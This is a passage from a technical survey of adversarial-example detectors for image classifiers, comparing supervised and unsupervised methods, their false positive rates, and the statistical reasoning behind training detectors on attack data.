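Lee and colleagues chose the weights α with a logistic regression on validation samples, which for attack detection are clean and attacked images. They estimated the class centres and covariances from clean data alone.

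The refinements account for much of the detector's performance, at least on out-of-distribution images, a task related to detecting attacks. Lee and colleagues gave SVHN digits to a network trained on CIFAR-10 and measured how many the detector caught at an FPR of 5%. It caught 55% using only the distance at the last layer, 91% with the other layers added, and 96% with the adjusted input as well. The fitted weights were introduced together with the extra layers, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

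### Detectors that examine only the image

KD+BU, LID and the Mahalanobis detector all read the target model's activations. Natural scene statistics (NSS) ignores the model and looks for traces that the attack left in the pixels. The method comes from research on image quality, where it serves to measure distortion. It first rescales every pixel by its surroundings:

m(i, j) = (I(i, j) − μ(i, j)) / (σ(i, j) + c),

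where I is the brightness at position (i, j), μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of brightness around that position, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In natural photographs, the values of m follow a characteristic bell-like curve, and manipulation changes its shape.

The features are the 18 parameters of curves fitted to these values. In the standard image-quality version, two describe the values themselves and the other 16 describe the products of neighbouring values, four for each of four directions. A support vector machine (SVM), which finds a boundary between two groups of points, then separates clean images from attacked ones.

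Kherchouche and colleagues, who adapted NSS to adversarial examples, trained it on 1,000 PGD examples. Aldahdooh and colleagues put its published detection rates against FGSM, BIM, CW and DeepFool at 90% or more on MNIST and ImageNet and between 80% and 89% on CIFAR-10. For their own tests, they trained it on PGD examples with six L-infinity limits, from about 8/255 to 0.5 (half a pixel's full range). The features come from fixed formulas, and the SVM, including its two adjustable settings, depends on the attacked images, so no part of NSS learns from clean data alone.

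*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach by computing 51 features for each image. Nine describe the image's frequencies, 39 describe the strength and direction of changes in brightness, and two describe edges and texture. The last measures how far the image departs from a reference set of normal images. A small classifier then uses these features to decide whether the image has been attacked. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, gave the best results.

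Yang and colleagues used 3,000 attacked and 3,000 normal images for each of FGSM, PGD and CW. They also used DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images based on ImageNet. They describe DAmageNet as reserved for testing, but their results include detectors trained on it, and their combined training set contains all four sources. DAmageNet was therefore an unknown attack only for the detectors trained on FGSM, PGD or CW alone.

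Yang and colleagues report accuracy, not FPR, but if a test has equal numbers of clean and attacked images, an accuracy of a means that the FPR is at most 2(1 − a), its value if every error is a false alarm. XGBoost scored 99.5% or more whenever it was tested on the attack it had trained on, so its FPR was at most 1% and its detection rate at least 99%. This is far better than the 2017 results for KD+BU, although the images and attacks differ. The limit applies only to clean images like those in the test, and compression or blur would also change the frequencies that the detector examines.

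The paper also offers a proof that clean and attacked images are linearly separable in these features, meaning that a flat boundary can divide them. But the proof constructs the boundary from one clean image and its attacked version, and does not show that a single boundary works for all images. The evidence for FeatureLens is therefore its test results.

### Which detectors count as supervised?

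NSS and FeatureLens are clearly supervised. The Mahalanobis detector and LID are harder to label because they use clean data to compute distances and attacked inputs only in the last step. Aldahdooh and colleagues class both as supervised.

Their definition is fairly strict, since it covers attack data used in "designing and training" the detector, and design includes choices that no training algorithm makes. Lee and colleagues, for example, plotted how well the distance at each layer of a network separated clean images from DeepFool examples. A developer who used only the best layer from that plot would not have trained the detector on attacks, but would still have used DeepFool examples to design it. The same is true of choosing the number of neighbours in LID, or the bandwidth in KD+BU, by checking which value catches the most attacks. Feinman and colleagues point out that the bandwidth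 can instead be set to the value that makes the clean training data most probable.

A detector can also use attack data only to set its threshold. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives each class in the Mahalanobis detector its own covariance matrix, estimated from clean images in a way that resists corrupted data. One version leaves out the least typical images, and another leaves out individual activations. The detector then computes a single distance for each image, and a binary classifier trained on clean and attacked images decides which distances to flag. As long as that classifier flags everything above some distance, the attack data affect only the threshold and not the order in which the detector ranks images, so its AUROC would be the same without them. In the detector by Lee and colleagues, by contrast, attack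 data set the layer weights and so affect the ranking.

Zhang and colleagues report that the newer design matched or beat LID and the 2018 Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-10 under FGSM and BIM. It did worse than the 2018 detector on CIFAR-100 under CW and DeepFool, probably because covariances are hard to estimate with many classes and activations.

A badly placed threshold can cause many errors even when a detector ranks inputs well. When Yang and colleagues trained FeatureLens with XGBoost on CW and tested it on DAmageNet, the AUROC was 0.99 but the accuracy was only 90%. The detector still ranked nearly all attacked images above clean ones, so much of the loss probably came from a threshold that suited CW but not DAmageNet.

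*Unsupervised Adversarial Detection without Extra Model* (Chyou, Su and Hsu, 2023) describes the detector whose label as supervised or unsupervised is most disputable. The method retrains the target classifier so that its raw scores for all the wrong classes stay close to one value, while the score for the right class stands out. An attack can then do little except lower the right class's score. The detector flags an image if its highest or lowest raw score is too low.

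The retraining uses attacks. In every batch, Chyou and colleagues alter 10% of the images with a five-step version of PGD, at an L-infinity limit of 8/255, that lowers the right class's score. They then penalise the network if the score of any wrong class stands out. They give several reasons for calling the method unsupervised:

- The network never learns to label an image as attacked.
- The training attack has a different goal from the standard ones and takes fewer steps.
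- The detector works against every white-box attack they tried, whereas supervised detectors, in their view, fail on unknown attacks.

The first two reasons describe how a detector uses attack data, but they do not show that the data are unimportant. The third makes the label "unsupervised" depend on test results, so a detector could become supervised as soon as someone found an attack it missed.

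In their own experiment, training on attacked images greatly improved detection of some attacks. Without those images, the detector caught 23.5% of PGD examples and 0.2% of DeepFool examples, with an FPR of 0%. With them, it caught 94.2% and 99.9%, with an FPR of 2.5%. The higher FPR may account for some of the improvement, but it is unlikely to explain gains this large. For AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, the detection rate was 99% without the attacked images and 100% with them.

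Chyou and colleagues also measured the 2.5% FPR only on images that the classifier labels correctly. The classifier's accuracy is about 86%, and they note that misclassified images tend to have low top scores and can fall below the threshold. If the detector flagged all of them, the FPR over all clean images would be about 16%.

A single label describes such cases poorly, so it is more useful to state every step that used attack data: training the detector or choosing its feature weights, other settings or threshold. The table lists these steps for the detectors above.

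| Detector | Steps that use only clean data | Steps that use attack data |
|---|---|---|
| KD+BU | Density and uncertainty | Weights of the two features |
| LID | Distances to neighbours at each layer | Weights of the layers |
| Mahalanobis, 2018 | Class centres and covariances | Weights of the layers |
| Mahalanobis, Zhang and colleagues | Class centres and covariances | Threshold |
| NSS | None | Classifier and its settings |
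| FeatureLens | Reference set for one feature | Classifier |
| Chyou and colleagues | Thresholds | Part of the target model's training |

The rule also helps in reading a test, because the attacks in the right-hand column are the detector's known attacks. In their benchmark, for instance, Aldahdooh and colleagues trained KD+BU and LID on 70% of the data for one attack and tested them on the other 30%, so every detection rate for these two detectors is for a known attack. They trained NSS only on PGD and also tested it on unknown attacks.

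## Unsupervised detectors: density, reconstruction and statistical tests

An unsupervised detector learns only from clean inputs, so its developer has to guess how an attack will make an input unusual. The altered input might be improbable or hard to reconstruct, or it might produce unusual activations in the network. The developer can set the false positive rate using only scores on clean inputs. At that rate, the guess determines which clean inputs the detector wrongly flags and how many attacks it catches.

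### Density: flagging improbable inputs

One approach is to model the probability of clean images and flag any image with a low one. PixelDefend, which Song and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses a network that predicts each pixel value from the values before it. Multiplying the predictions gives the probability of the whole image:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

PixelDefend ranks an image's probability, p(x), among those of the training images and flags the image if it ranks too low. An attack that shifts every pixel slightly makes each one harder to predict from its neighbours, and these small reductions in probability multiply. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image becomes 1% less probable, p(x) falls by a factor of about 26 trillion.

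The density p(x) can differ more between two clean images than between a clean image and its attacked version. Gravel or foliage is hard to predict pixel by pixel, so a clean photograph of it has a low p(x). A photograph of an airplane against a clear sky has a high p(x), perhaps even after an attack. A density detector therefore tends to flag detailed clean images and miss attacks on plain ones.

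Developers can also model the network's activations instead of the pixels. Kernel density, one of the two features in KD+BU, does this for the last hidden layer. Raghuram and colleagues describe a detector by Zheng and Hong that fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to each class. They see the number of dimensions as its main weakness. For example, a single layer in their own CIFAR-10 network can have 65,536 activations, more than the number of training images.

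One-class classifiers learn a boundary around most of the clean data without estimating its density. In a one-class SVM, the developer sets an upper limit on the share of training points outside the boundary, which gives rough control of the FPR. NIC, a detector from 2019, trains one-class classifiers on the activations of single layers and of pairs of neighbouring layers. The pairs can expose an input that looks normal at each layer but changes unusually between them. False positives can add up across classifiers. If ten classifiers each flag a different 1% of clean inputs, a detector that rejects every flagged input has an FPR of 10%. NIC instead combines the results with another one-class classifier.

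Le Lan and Dinh raised a more basic objection in 2021: density depends on the coordinates that describe the data. Suppose each clean input is a single number x between 0 and 1 with density 2x, so that values near 0 are rare. A density detector with an FPR of 5% flags every x below 0.22. Now suppose that the same data arrive as v = x⁴. This loses no information, but the density per unit of v is

2x / 4x³ = 1 / (2x²),

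which is lowest when x is large. The detector still has a perfect model and an FPR of 5%, but it now flags every x above 0.97.

The same thing can happen with images. A change of coordinates divides the density at each point by how much it stretches the space there. If the stretching varies from point to point, it can change how the inputs rank by density. With u = x² in the example above, every input has a density of 1, so no ranking remains. Even a perfect density model may therefore not rank attacks below clean inputs, and a more accurate model may not be a better detector.

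One possible reply is that pixel values are a reasonable choice of coordinates because the attacker's limit ε is in the same units. Even so, only tests can show whether attacked images have low density in pixel space. Another reply is to use the ratio of two densities, since the stretching from a change of coordinates cancels out. But this requires a second model, and if that model describes attacked inputs, the detector becomes supervised.

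Raghuram and colleagues raise a different doubt, that an attacked image may not be improbable, because it starts as a valid image and changes very little. They suggest that an attacked image of a cat labelled "truck" still looks typical for a cat and is unusual only for a truck. A detector would then need to compare the image with particular classes, not with clean images in general.

### Reconstruction and consistency

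MagNet, which Meng and Chen published in 2017, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder trains on clean images, and the method relies on it rebuilding attacked ones less accurately. The detector score is the size of the reconstruction error r = x − R(x), where x is the input image and R(x) is the rebuilt image.

Small perturbations barely raise this error. Suppose the autoencoder works ideally and removes the attacker's change δ completely, so that R(x + δ) = R(x). The mean squared error over all pixels is then

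mean (r + δ)² = mean r² + 2 · mean (rδ) + mean δ².

If δ is unrelated to r, the middle term is close to zero and the attack adds mean δ² to the mean squared error. With an L-infinity limit of 0.01, that is at most 0.0001. If the root-mean-square error on a typical clean image is 0.05 per pixel, the attack raises it to about 0.051. A limit of 8/255 raises it to at most 0.059. A clean image with more detail could easily have an error of 0.08, and the detector would flag it before either of these attacked images. If the autoencoder copies the change into its output instead of removing it, the error doesn't rise at all.

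Cintas, Speakman and colleagues measured how well the mean reconstruction error detects adversarial examples (*Detecting Adversarial Attacks via Subset Scanning of Autoencoder Activations and Reconstruction Error*, 2020). They ran four attacks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, with a limit of 0.01 for FGSM and BIM. The AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.75 in seven of the eight tests, and 0.94 for HopSkipJump on Fashion-MNIST.

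Averaging over the image discards useful information about where the errors are. Cintas and colleagues therefore compared the error at each pixel with the errors of 7,000 clean images at the same place. The share of clean images with an error at least as large is the pixel's p-value. They then searched for a group of pixels with small p-values. If k pixels all have p-values of at most α, the group scores

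k · ln(1/α),

and the detector takes the highest-scoring group. Fifty pixels with p-values of 0.01 score 230, while a single pixel with a p-value of 0.0001 scores only 9. This raised the AUROC on MNIST to at least 0.98 for every attack.

The gain on Fashion-MNIST was much smaller, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.70 for three of the attacks. Cintas and colleagues suggest that this autoencoder rebuilt images less accurately, so clean images were more likely to contain groups of large errors by chance. Searching the autoencoder's first-layer activations instead of its reconstruction errors gave AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.97 on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC for FGSM was only 0.76 with a perturbation limit of 0.10, about three times the usual 8/255.

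The same experiments tested the effect of attacks in the supposedly clean training data. When BIM examples made up 1% of the autoencoder's training images, the AUROC for detecting BIM on Fashion-MNIST fell from 0.96 to 0.91, and at 9% it fell to 0.82.

A change too small to stand out in the pixels can still have a large effect on the classifier. MagNet therefore also compares the classifier's output for an image with its output for the rebuilt version. Feature squeezing, by Xu, Evans and Qi, does this without an autoencoder. Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain*, describe its two kinds of simplification, which are using fewer colour levels and smoothing the image. The detector score is the largest change in the class probabilities F:

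A(x) = maxₛ ‖F(x) − F(s(x))‖₁,

where s stands for each simplification in turn.

Rounding pixel values to fewer levels works best on images like those in MNIST. If a pixel is fully black or white, rounding to those two levels undoes any change smaller than half the range. Colour photographs contain many intermediate values. With 16 levels, the steps are 17 apart on the scale of 0 to 255, so a shift of 8 moves a randomly chosen value to another level 47% of the time. The change is then 17 instead of 8, so rounding scatters the attacker's pattern without reducing its average size.

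Feature squeezing can wrongly flag clean images whose label depends on fine detail or that lie close to a class boundary. It can also miss attacks that survive the simplification. In tests by Mizrahi and colleagues, it did better on average against FGSM than against CW or AutoAttack.

In speech recognition, too, the best method can depend on the attack. *Comparing Unsupervised Detection Algorithms for Audio Adversarial Examples* (Choosaksakunwiboon, Pizzi and Kao, 2022) evaluated methods including two kinds of autoencoder, a one-class SVM and an isolation forest. An isolation forest splits the data at random until each recording stands alone, and unusual recordings tend to need fewer splits. It was among the methods that worked against a simple attack. Against a more elaborate attack that accounted for what people can hear, an autoencoder still had a high detection rate but a slightly higher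 FPR.

### Testing a batch of inputs

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. In 2017, Grosse and colleagues used one to compare a batch of inputs with a set of clean ones. Their measure was the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = E[κ(x, x′)] + E[κ(y, y′)] − 2E[κ(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are clean inputs, y and y′ come from the batch, E is an average, and κ measures similarity, with higher values for inputs that are closer together. If both sets have the same distribution, inputs are on average as similar across the sets as within them, and the MMD is zero.

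Testing images in a batch combines weak evidence from each one, because a slight shift that means little in one image is hard to explain by chance when it appears in a hundred. Zhou and colleagues found that an MMD test detected 91% of batches with 100 adversarial examples, 78% with 50 and 59% with 20.

The test loses power quickly when most of the batch is clean. If a share π of the inputs comes from an attack, the MMD is π times its value for a fully attacked batch, and MMD² is π² times its value. MMD² therefore falls to 4% of its full value when 20% of the batch is attacked, and to 0.01% when 1% is attacked. The test is unlikely to detect a single altered image sent among many ordinary ones.

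An alarm also doesn't show which inputs in the batch were attacked. Zhou and colleagues suggest responding to an alarm by starting other defences or having a person review the batch. Grosse and colleagues detected individual attacked inputs by adding an "adversarial" class to the classifier and training it on attacks, which made that part of their method supervised.

USAD, the newer test by Zhou and colleagues, addresses the need for large batches. They argue that MMD mainly compares averages and can miss a difference in spread. USAD measures the spread of the classifier's activations directly:

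V = E[κ(x, x)] − E[κ(x, x′)].

If the inputs are all alike, the two terms are nearly equal and V is small. USAD compares V for the batch with V for the clean set. It also adds random noise to the inputs and compares how the activations vary. With batches of 10 adversarial examples and a limit of 4/255, it detected almost every batch.

### A p-value for each input

A statistical test can also judge a single input, by comparing its score with those of n clean inputs. Its p-value is

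p = (1 + number of clean scores at least as high) / (n + 1).

Flagging every input with p ≤ α gives the same result as setting the threshold by the ranking rule described earlier, so the FPR is at most α on average. A p-value of 0.01 means that about 1% of clean inputs would look at least as unusual, not that the input has a 99% chance of being adversarial.

P-values are especially useful for combining evidence from several layers, because they put every layer on the same scale without attack data. Deep k-nearest neighbours (DKNN), which Papernot and McDaniel proposed in 2018, finds the stored clean images whose activations are closest to those of the input. It then tests whether unusually many of them belong to a class other than the predicted one. JTLA, the detector that Raghuram and colleagues published in 2021, extends this idea in four steps:

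1. At each layer, find the k nearest clean images and count how many belong to each class.
2. Measure how unusual the counts are, first for an input with the predicted label and then for an input that truly belongs to each possible class.
3. Convert each measurement into a p-value and combine the p-values across layers.
4. Compare the result for the predicted class with the best result for any other class.

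The measurement in the second step is

T = Σᵢ kᵢ ln(kᵢ / (k πᵢ)),

where kᵢ is the number of neighbours in class i and πᵢ is the share usually found there for clean images. Suppose the classifier labels an image "truck", and its ten nearest neighbours are three trucks, six cats and a dog. If clean images with that label usually have 90% trucks, 5% cats and 5% dogs as neighbours, T is 12.3. With nine trucks and a cat, it would be only 0.7. JTLA then makes the comparison for real cats. If their neighbours are usually 70% cats, 20% dogs and 10% trucks, the same ten neighbours give a T of 1.7, so the image looks much more like a cat.

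JTLA can combine the layers with Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of their p-values. If three layers were independent and had p-values of 0.04, 0.03 and 0.05, the combined p-value would be 0.0035. Layers of one network are not independent, so that figure exaggerates the evidence. JTLA avoids this problem by setting its final threshold from the scores of clean inputs. In the tests, Fisher's method mostly did as well as or better than two alternatives that don't assume independence.

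Write q(c) for the product of the p-values for class c, and ŷ for the predicted label. The detector score is

A(x) = ln [max q(c) / q(ŷ)],

where the maximum is over all classes except ŷ. The table gives three made-up examples with three layers each.

| Image labelled "truck" | P-values for "truck" | P-values for the best other class | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked cat | 0.04, 0.03, 0.05 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 | 7.6 |
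| Clean truck | 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.01 | −11.0 |
| Clean cat that the classifier gets wrong | 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 | 1.6 |

JTLA's false positives are probably clean images that resemble another class more than the predicted one, including many that the classifier misclassifies. An unusual-looking but unmistakable truck could have low p-values for "truck" and still avoid being flagged, because it would fit every other class even less well.

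### JTLA compared with supervised detectors

Raghuram and colleagues compared JTLA with three other unsupervised detectors and two supervised ones, LID and the 2018 Mahalanobis detector. They split the test images of MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 into five parts, then built the detectors on four parts and tested them on the fifth, rotating the test part. The supervised detectors were also trained on attacked versions of the four parts. In the main tests, these came from the same attack as the test examples, which should have given LID and Mahalanobis an advantage.

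Even so, JTLA had the highest average precision in almost every test. Mahalanobis did well in some tests and poorly in others, while LID did poorly in nearly all of them. Both LID and Mahalanobis did much worse than in the results Lee and colleagues published in 2018. Differences in the attacks may explain part of this, since Raghuram and colleagues deliberately chose the settings with the smallest changes, with a limit of only 1/255 for PGD.

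JTLA also had trouble detecting such small changes. On CIFAR-10, the version with Fisher's method had an average precision of 0.77 against PGD and 0.97 against CW. Using every layer helped most on SVHN, where it raised the average precision against PGD from 0.63 with only the last layer to 0.74. Against CW on CIFAR-10, the last layer alone did as well as all the layers together, probably because CW works directly on the raw class scores that the last layer produces.

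In further tests, the supervised detectors were trained on one attack and tested on another, with varying attack strengths. When trained on CW, Mahalanobis detected PGD about as well as JTLA on CIFAR-10, but JTLA did better on SVHN. When trained on PGD, Mahalanobis did poorly against CW on all three datasets. Odds, an unsupervised method that measures how the class scores respond to noise, was the best detector of CW on CIFAR-10, followed by JTLA.

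The result was reversed for out-of-distribution images. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the detectors had to flag SVHN digits in one test and CIFAR-100 objects in another. JTLA did better than DKNN and another unsupervised method but worse than Mahalanobis.

Raghuram and colleagues trained the Mahalanobis detector on half of the outlier classes and tested it on the other half, along with images of random pixels. The held-out classes still came from the same collection as the training classes, so a detector trained on some SVHN digits only had to recognise other digits photographed in the same way. Raghuram and colleagues argue that an operator is unlikely to have such a good sample of future outliers.

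### Three detectors from 2025

U-CAN, by Mizrahi and colleagues, is designed to improve the activations that detectors such as DKNN compare. It leaves the target classifier unchanged and attaches a small network to each of several layers. Each network maps its layer's activations to a point on a sphere and learns a centre for every class. The training rule, which comes from face recognition, requires each point to be closer to its own class's centre than to any other by a set angle. This packs each class tightly, so a small shift should be easier to detect. U-CAN then keeps the layers that separate the classes best and passes their outputs to an existing detector.

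Mizrahi and colleagues combined U-CAN with DKNN and with deep neural rejection (DNR), which trains extra classifiers on several layers and rejects inputs on which those layers are inconsistent. They used CIFAR-10, a set of mammal photographs and six ImageNet classes, with three classifiers for each. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, CW and AutoAttack.

The networks trained only on clean images, but Mizrahi and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score in each experiment, which requires attacked images. F1 combines precision and the detection rate. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, it is

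F1 = 2D / (1 + D + F),

where D is the detection rate and F is the FPR. Flagging every image gives an F1 of 67%, and many of DNR's scores without U-CAN are close to that. Some scores for feature squeezing are far lower, down to 10% at a limit of 8/255, so the search for its best threshold must have missed better ones.

The best F1 also limits how good the FPR at 95% detection can be. The threshold that catches 95% of attacks cannot have a higher F1 than the best threshold, so

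FPR at 95% detection ≥ 1.9 / F1 − 1.95.

The table applies this formula to the average F1 scores at a limit of 8/255, assuming equal numbers of clean and attacked images and a fine enough search for the best threshold.

| Lowest possible average FPR at 95% detection | FGSM | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKNN | 66% | 25% | 40% | 46% |
| U-CAN with DKNN | 52% | 12% | 24% | 32% |
| U-CAN with DNR | 43% | 5% | 20% | 26% |

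U-CAN clearly raises the F1 scores, but at a 95% detection rate on AutoAttack examples, it would still flag at least a quarter of clean images on average. The actual false positive rates could be much higher than those in the table.

Li and Shoukry (2025), in *KoALA*, describe a detector that compares two ways of choosing a label. Each class has a prototype c, which for their CIFAR-10 classifier is the average list of activations for that class. KoALA measures the distance from each prototype to the input's activations p in two ways. One is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

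KL(c ‖ p) = Σᵢ cᵢ ln(cᵢ / pᵢ),

which is sensitive to small changes spread over many activations. The other counts the activations that differ from the prototype by more than a set fraction of the average difference, and is sensitive to large changes in a few of them. KoALA flags the input if the two measures select different classes. Because the rule is a simple disagreement, the detector has no score threshold that an operator could move to reach a chosen FPR.

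Li and Shoukry prove that an attack of limited size cannot make both measures choose the same wrong class if the prototypes are far enough apart and both measures choose the right class for the clean image. The proof therefore covers only clean images that are not false positives. The conditions depend on the true class, so an operator cannot check them for a new input.

In tests with PGD at a perturbation limit of 2/255, the conditions held for 3,345 of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and KoALA detected every attack on those images. On Tiny-ImageNet, the conditions held for only 510 of 5,000. Across all images, the basic version reportedly detected 81% of attacks with an FPR of 5.2% on CIFAR-10, and 85% with an FPR of 44% on Tiny-ImageNet.

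These rates mix detection with classification. An attacked image counts as detected if KoALA still labels it correctly, and a clean image counts as a false positive if both measures choose the same wrong label. The 44% for Tiny-ImageNet therefore includes ordinary classification errors. A stricter test on CIFAR-10 used only images that KoALA had accepted before the attack, and counted an attack as detected only if KoALA flagged it. In that test, KoALA detected 64% of PGD attacks, and an extended version with better-separated prototypes detected 71%.

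The FPR on CIFAR-10 is also uncertain. Li and Shoukry report accuracies on clean images of 95%, 85% and 74% in different tables for what appears to be the same basic detector. If flagged images count as errors in the lowest figure, the detector could be wrongly flagging up to 26% of clean images.

*A Few Large Shifts*, by Yun and colleagues, looks for inconsistencies between layers. It assumes that an attack's effect grows sharply at a few points in the network instead of building up evenly. To test this, Yun and colleagues compared clean images with attacked and harmlessly altered versions across 12 combinations of dataset and classifier, measuring how much the difference grew from each layer to the next. The growth exceeded a limit based on harmless changes for 88% of attacked images and 4% of harmlessly altered ones. On average, 70% of an attack's total growth happened between two consecutive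 layers.

A deployed detector has no clean version to compare with, so it needs indirect signs of such a jump. Yun and colleagues train small networks on clean images to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last hidden layer. If eₖ is the squared error at layer k and there are n such layers, the first score is

RT(x) = (ln n − H) · ln(mean eₖ).

H is the entropy of the errors after a softmax turns them into shares. It equals ln n when all the errors are equal and falls towards zero when one layer's error is much larger than the others. The first factor therefore measures how concentrated the errors are, and the second measures their overall size.

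The second score, LT, is based on the final output. The detector applies a few slight transformations to the image. It has learned these from clean data so that they change the activations but not the label. LT is high if the class probabilities change a lot compared with the activations. It also gives more weight to images the classifier was already unsure about.

The detector ranks each score among those of clean images and converts the rank to a position on a standard bell curve. The final score is the sum of the squares:

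RLT(x) = RTₙ² + LTₙ²,

where the subscript n marks the converted scores. Squaring means that unusually low scores count as suspicious too. This can be useful for RT, because the logarithm is negative when the average error is below 1, and concentrated errors then push the score down instead of up.

But it also adds false positives. If the two converted scores were independent on clean images, about a quarter of the flagged clean images would have below-average values on both. Yun and colleagues report strong detection on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with much less extra computation than detectors that use a large second model.

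## Known and unknown attacks: when attack data lowers false positives

An unsupervised detector relies on a guess about how adversarial examples differ from clean inputs, and examples of an attack can replace that guess with measurements. A theorem from statistics implies that, with enough data, using these measurements never raises the lowest FPR a detector can reach on that attack at a given detection rate. The theorem does not guarantee this for attacks missing from the examples.

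### The best possible detector for one attack

The theorem is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, published in 1933. Suppose that a detector reduces each input to a list of features z. Write p₀(z) for the density of clean inputs and p₁(z) for the density of inputs from one particular attack. Among all detectors that use these features and have a given FPR, none catches more of the attack than the one that flags an input when the ratio

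Λ(z) = p₁(z) / p₀(z)

is above a threshold t.

The proof compares the ratio test with any other rule that has the same FPR. The two rules differ on two groups of inputs: those that only the ratio test flags, and those that only the other rule flags. Because the FPRs are equal, the two groups contain equal shares of the clean inputs. But Λ is above t throughout the first group and at most t throughout the second, so the first group contains at least as many attacks. By the same reasoning, if the detection rate is fixed instead, for example at 95%, the ratio test has the lowest possible FPR.

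The case for attack data then goes as follows:

1. A classifier trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked inputs estimates p₁ / (p₀ + p₁), which equals Λ / (1 + Λ). This rises with Λ, so a threshold on the classifier's output is also a threshold on the ratio.
2. With enough data and a flexible enough classifier, the estimate approaches the true ratio for the training attack.
3. For that attack, an unsupervised detector with the same features can therefore match the supervised one but not beat it.
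4. For a different attack with density p₂, the best score is p₂ / p₀. The detector still computes p₁ / p₀, and nothing in its training makes the two rank inputs alike.

Density detectors fit the same scheme. They flag inputs with a low p₀, or equivalently a high 1 / p₀. This score is best when attacks are spread evenly over the feature space, so using it amounts to assuming that they are. The unsupervised version of *SpaNN* makes this assumption explicit by labeling random inputs as attacks during training.

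The second and third steps may not always hold. A classifier trained on few attack examples may estimate the ratio badly, and the lemma applies only to detectors that use the same features. JTLA could therefore beat two supervised detectors on known attacks without contradicting the lemma, because it uses different features.

### An example with two attacks

Suppose that a detector uses two features, and that for clean inputs each follows an independent bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Attack A adds 3 to the first feature, and attack B adds 3 to the second. For attack A the ratio is

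Λ(z) = exp(3z₁ − 4.5),

which depends only on the first feature. A detector trained on plenty of data from A therefore learns to flag inputs with a high z₁. An FPR of 5% puts the threshold at 1.645, and 91% of A's inputs lie above it. Attack B doesn't change z₁ at all, so the detector flags B's inputs exactly as often as clean ones.

An unsupervised detector could instead flag inputs far from the centre, where z₁² + z₂² is large. It treats both attacks alike.

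| Detector | A caught at 5% FPR | B caught at 5% FPR | FPR at 95% detection of A | FPR at 95% detection of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 91% | 5% | 9% | 95% |
| Distance from the centre | 77% | 77% | 28% | 28% |

Attack data cut the FPR to a third for the known attack and more than tripled it for the unknown one.

The distance detector does well here partly because there are only two features. With 100 features, the sum of squares for clean inputs averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 14, while an attack that shifts one feature by 3 adds only 9 on average. At a 5% FPR, the detector then catches about 16% of either attack instead of 77%. To catch 95%, it would have to flag about 86% of clean inputs.

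The extra 98 features affect the trained detector much less, because it learns to give them little weight. Even if it had to estimate the direction of A's shift from just 100 clean and 100 attacked inputs, it would still catch about 86% of A at a 5% FPR. Real networks have thousands of activations, so attack data may help more in practice than the two-feature example suggests, at least for known attacks.

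### The same features with and without attack data

Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob (2022), in *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks*, ran a comparison close to the one in the argument. They gave the same features to two support vector machines (SVMs), one trained on clean and attacked inputs and the other, a one-class SVM, trained only on clean inputs.

Goibert and colleagues tested LID, Mahalanobis distance and their own method, which treats the network as a graph. A connection's strength is the size of its weight multiplied by the activation that feeds it. They keep only the connections whose weights grew least during training, because they hypothesize that attacks use these connections and clean inputs mostly don't. They then add these connections one at a time, strongest first, and record when separate groups of neurons join up. This record is called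 a persistence diagram.

The table gives their AUROCs for PGD on SVHN, with a perturbation limit of 0.01. They report no FPRs, so the last two columns give FPRs calculated from the AUROCs, assuming that clean and adversarial scores follow normal distributions with equal variance.

| Features | AUROC with attack data | AUROC without | Implied FPR at 95% detection, with | Implied FPR, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
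| Persistence diagram | 0.884 | 0.873 | 48% | 51% |
| LID | 0.835 | 0.776 | 61% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.772 | 0.712 | 72% | 80% |

All three differences are in the direction the lemma predicts. The difference for persistence diagrams is small enough to be chance, and much smaller than the difference between feature types. Persistence diagrams without attack data beat both other feature types with it, so choosing good features mattered more in this test than having attack data.

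Goibert and colleagues instead conclude that supervised results give a "false sense of security" because nobody can know in advance which attack will be used. But their unsupervised results may also have benefited from attack data. They chose settings such as the number of neighbours in LID by cross-validation, and for CIFAR-100 they adapted the settings to each attack.

*Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020), by Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues, reports a larger gain. They trained an autoencoder on clean activations at each of several layers and measured its reconstruction error and the length of its compressed code. An SVM trained on these measurements for the tested attack had an average AUROC of 0.944 for CW over two networks and three datasets. An isolation forest trained on the same measurements from clean images averaged 0.754. For DeepFool,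 the averages were 0.896 and 0.749.

Part of this gap comes from the noisy images in the test, which Wójcik and colleagues, following Lee and colleagues, counted as clean. The SVM's training data included such images, but the isolation forest's did not. Flagging random noise as unusual would therefore have lowered the isolation forest's AUROC, even though its training prepared it to flag unusual images.

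### Training on one attack and testing on another

Wójcik and colleagues also trained their supervised detector only on FGSM, the simplest attack, and tested it on three others. The next table shows the AUROCs averaged over the same networks and datasets. In it, the supervised detectors use the full compressed codes, and the clean-only detector uses the two numbers per layer.

| Tested attack | Trained on the same attack | Trained on FGSM | Trained on clean images |
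|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.996 | 0.948 | 0.930 |
| DeepFool | 0.894 | 0.792 | 0.749 |
| CW | 0.968 | 0.914 | 0.754 |

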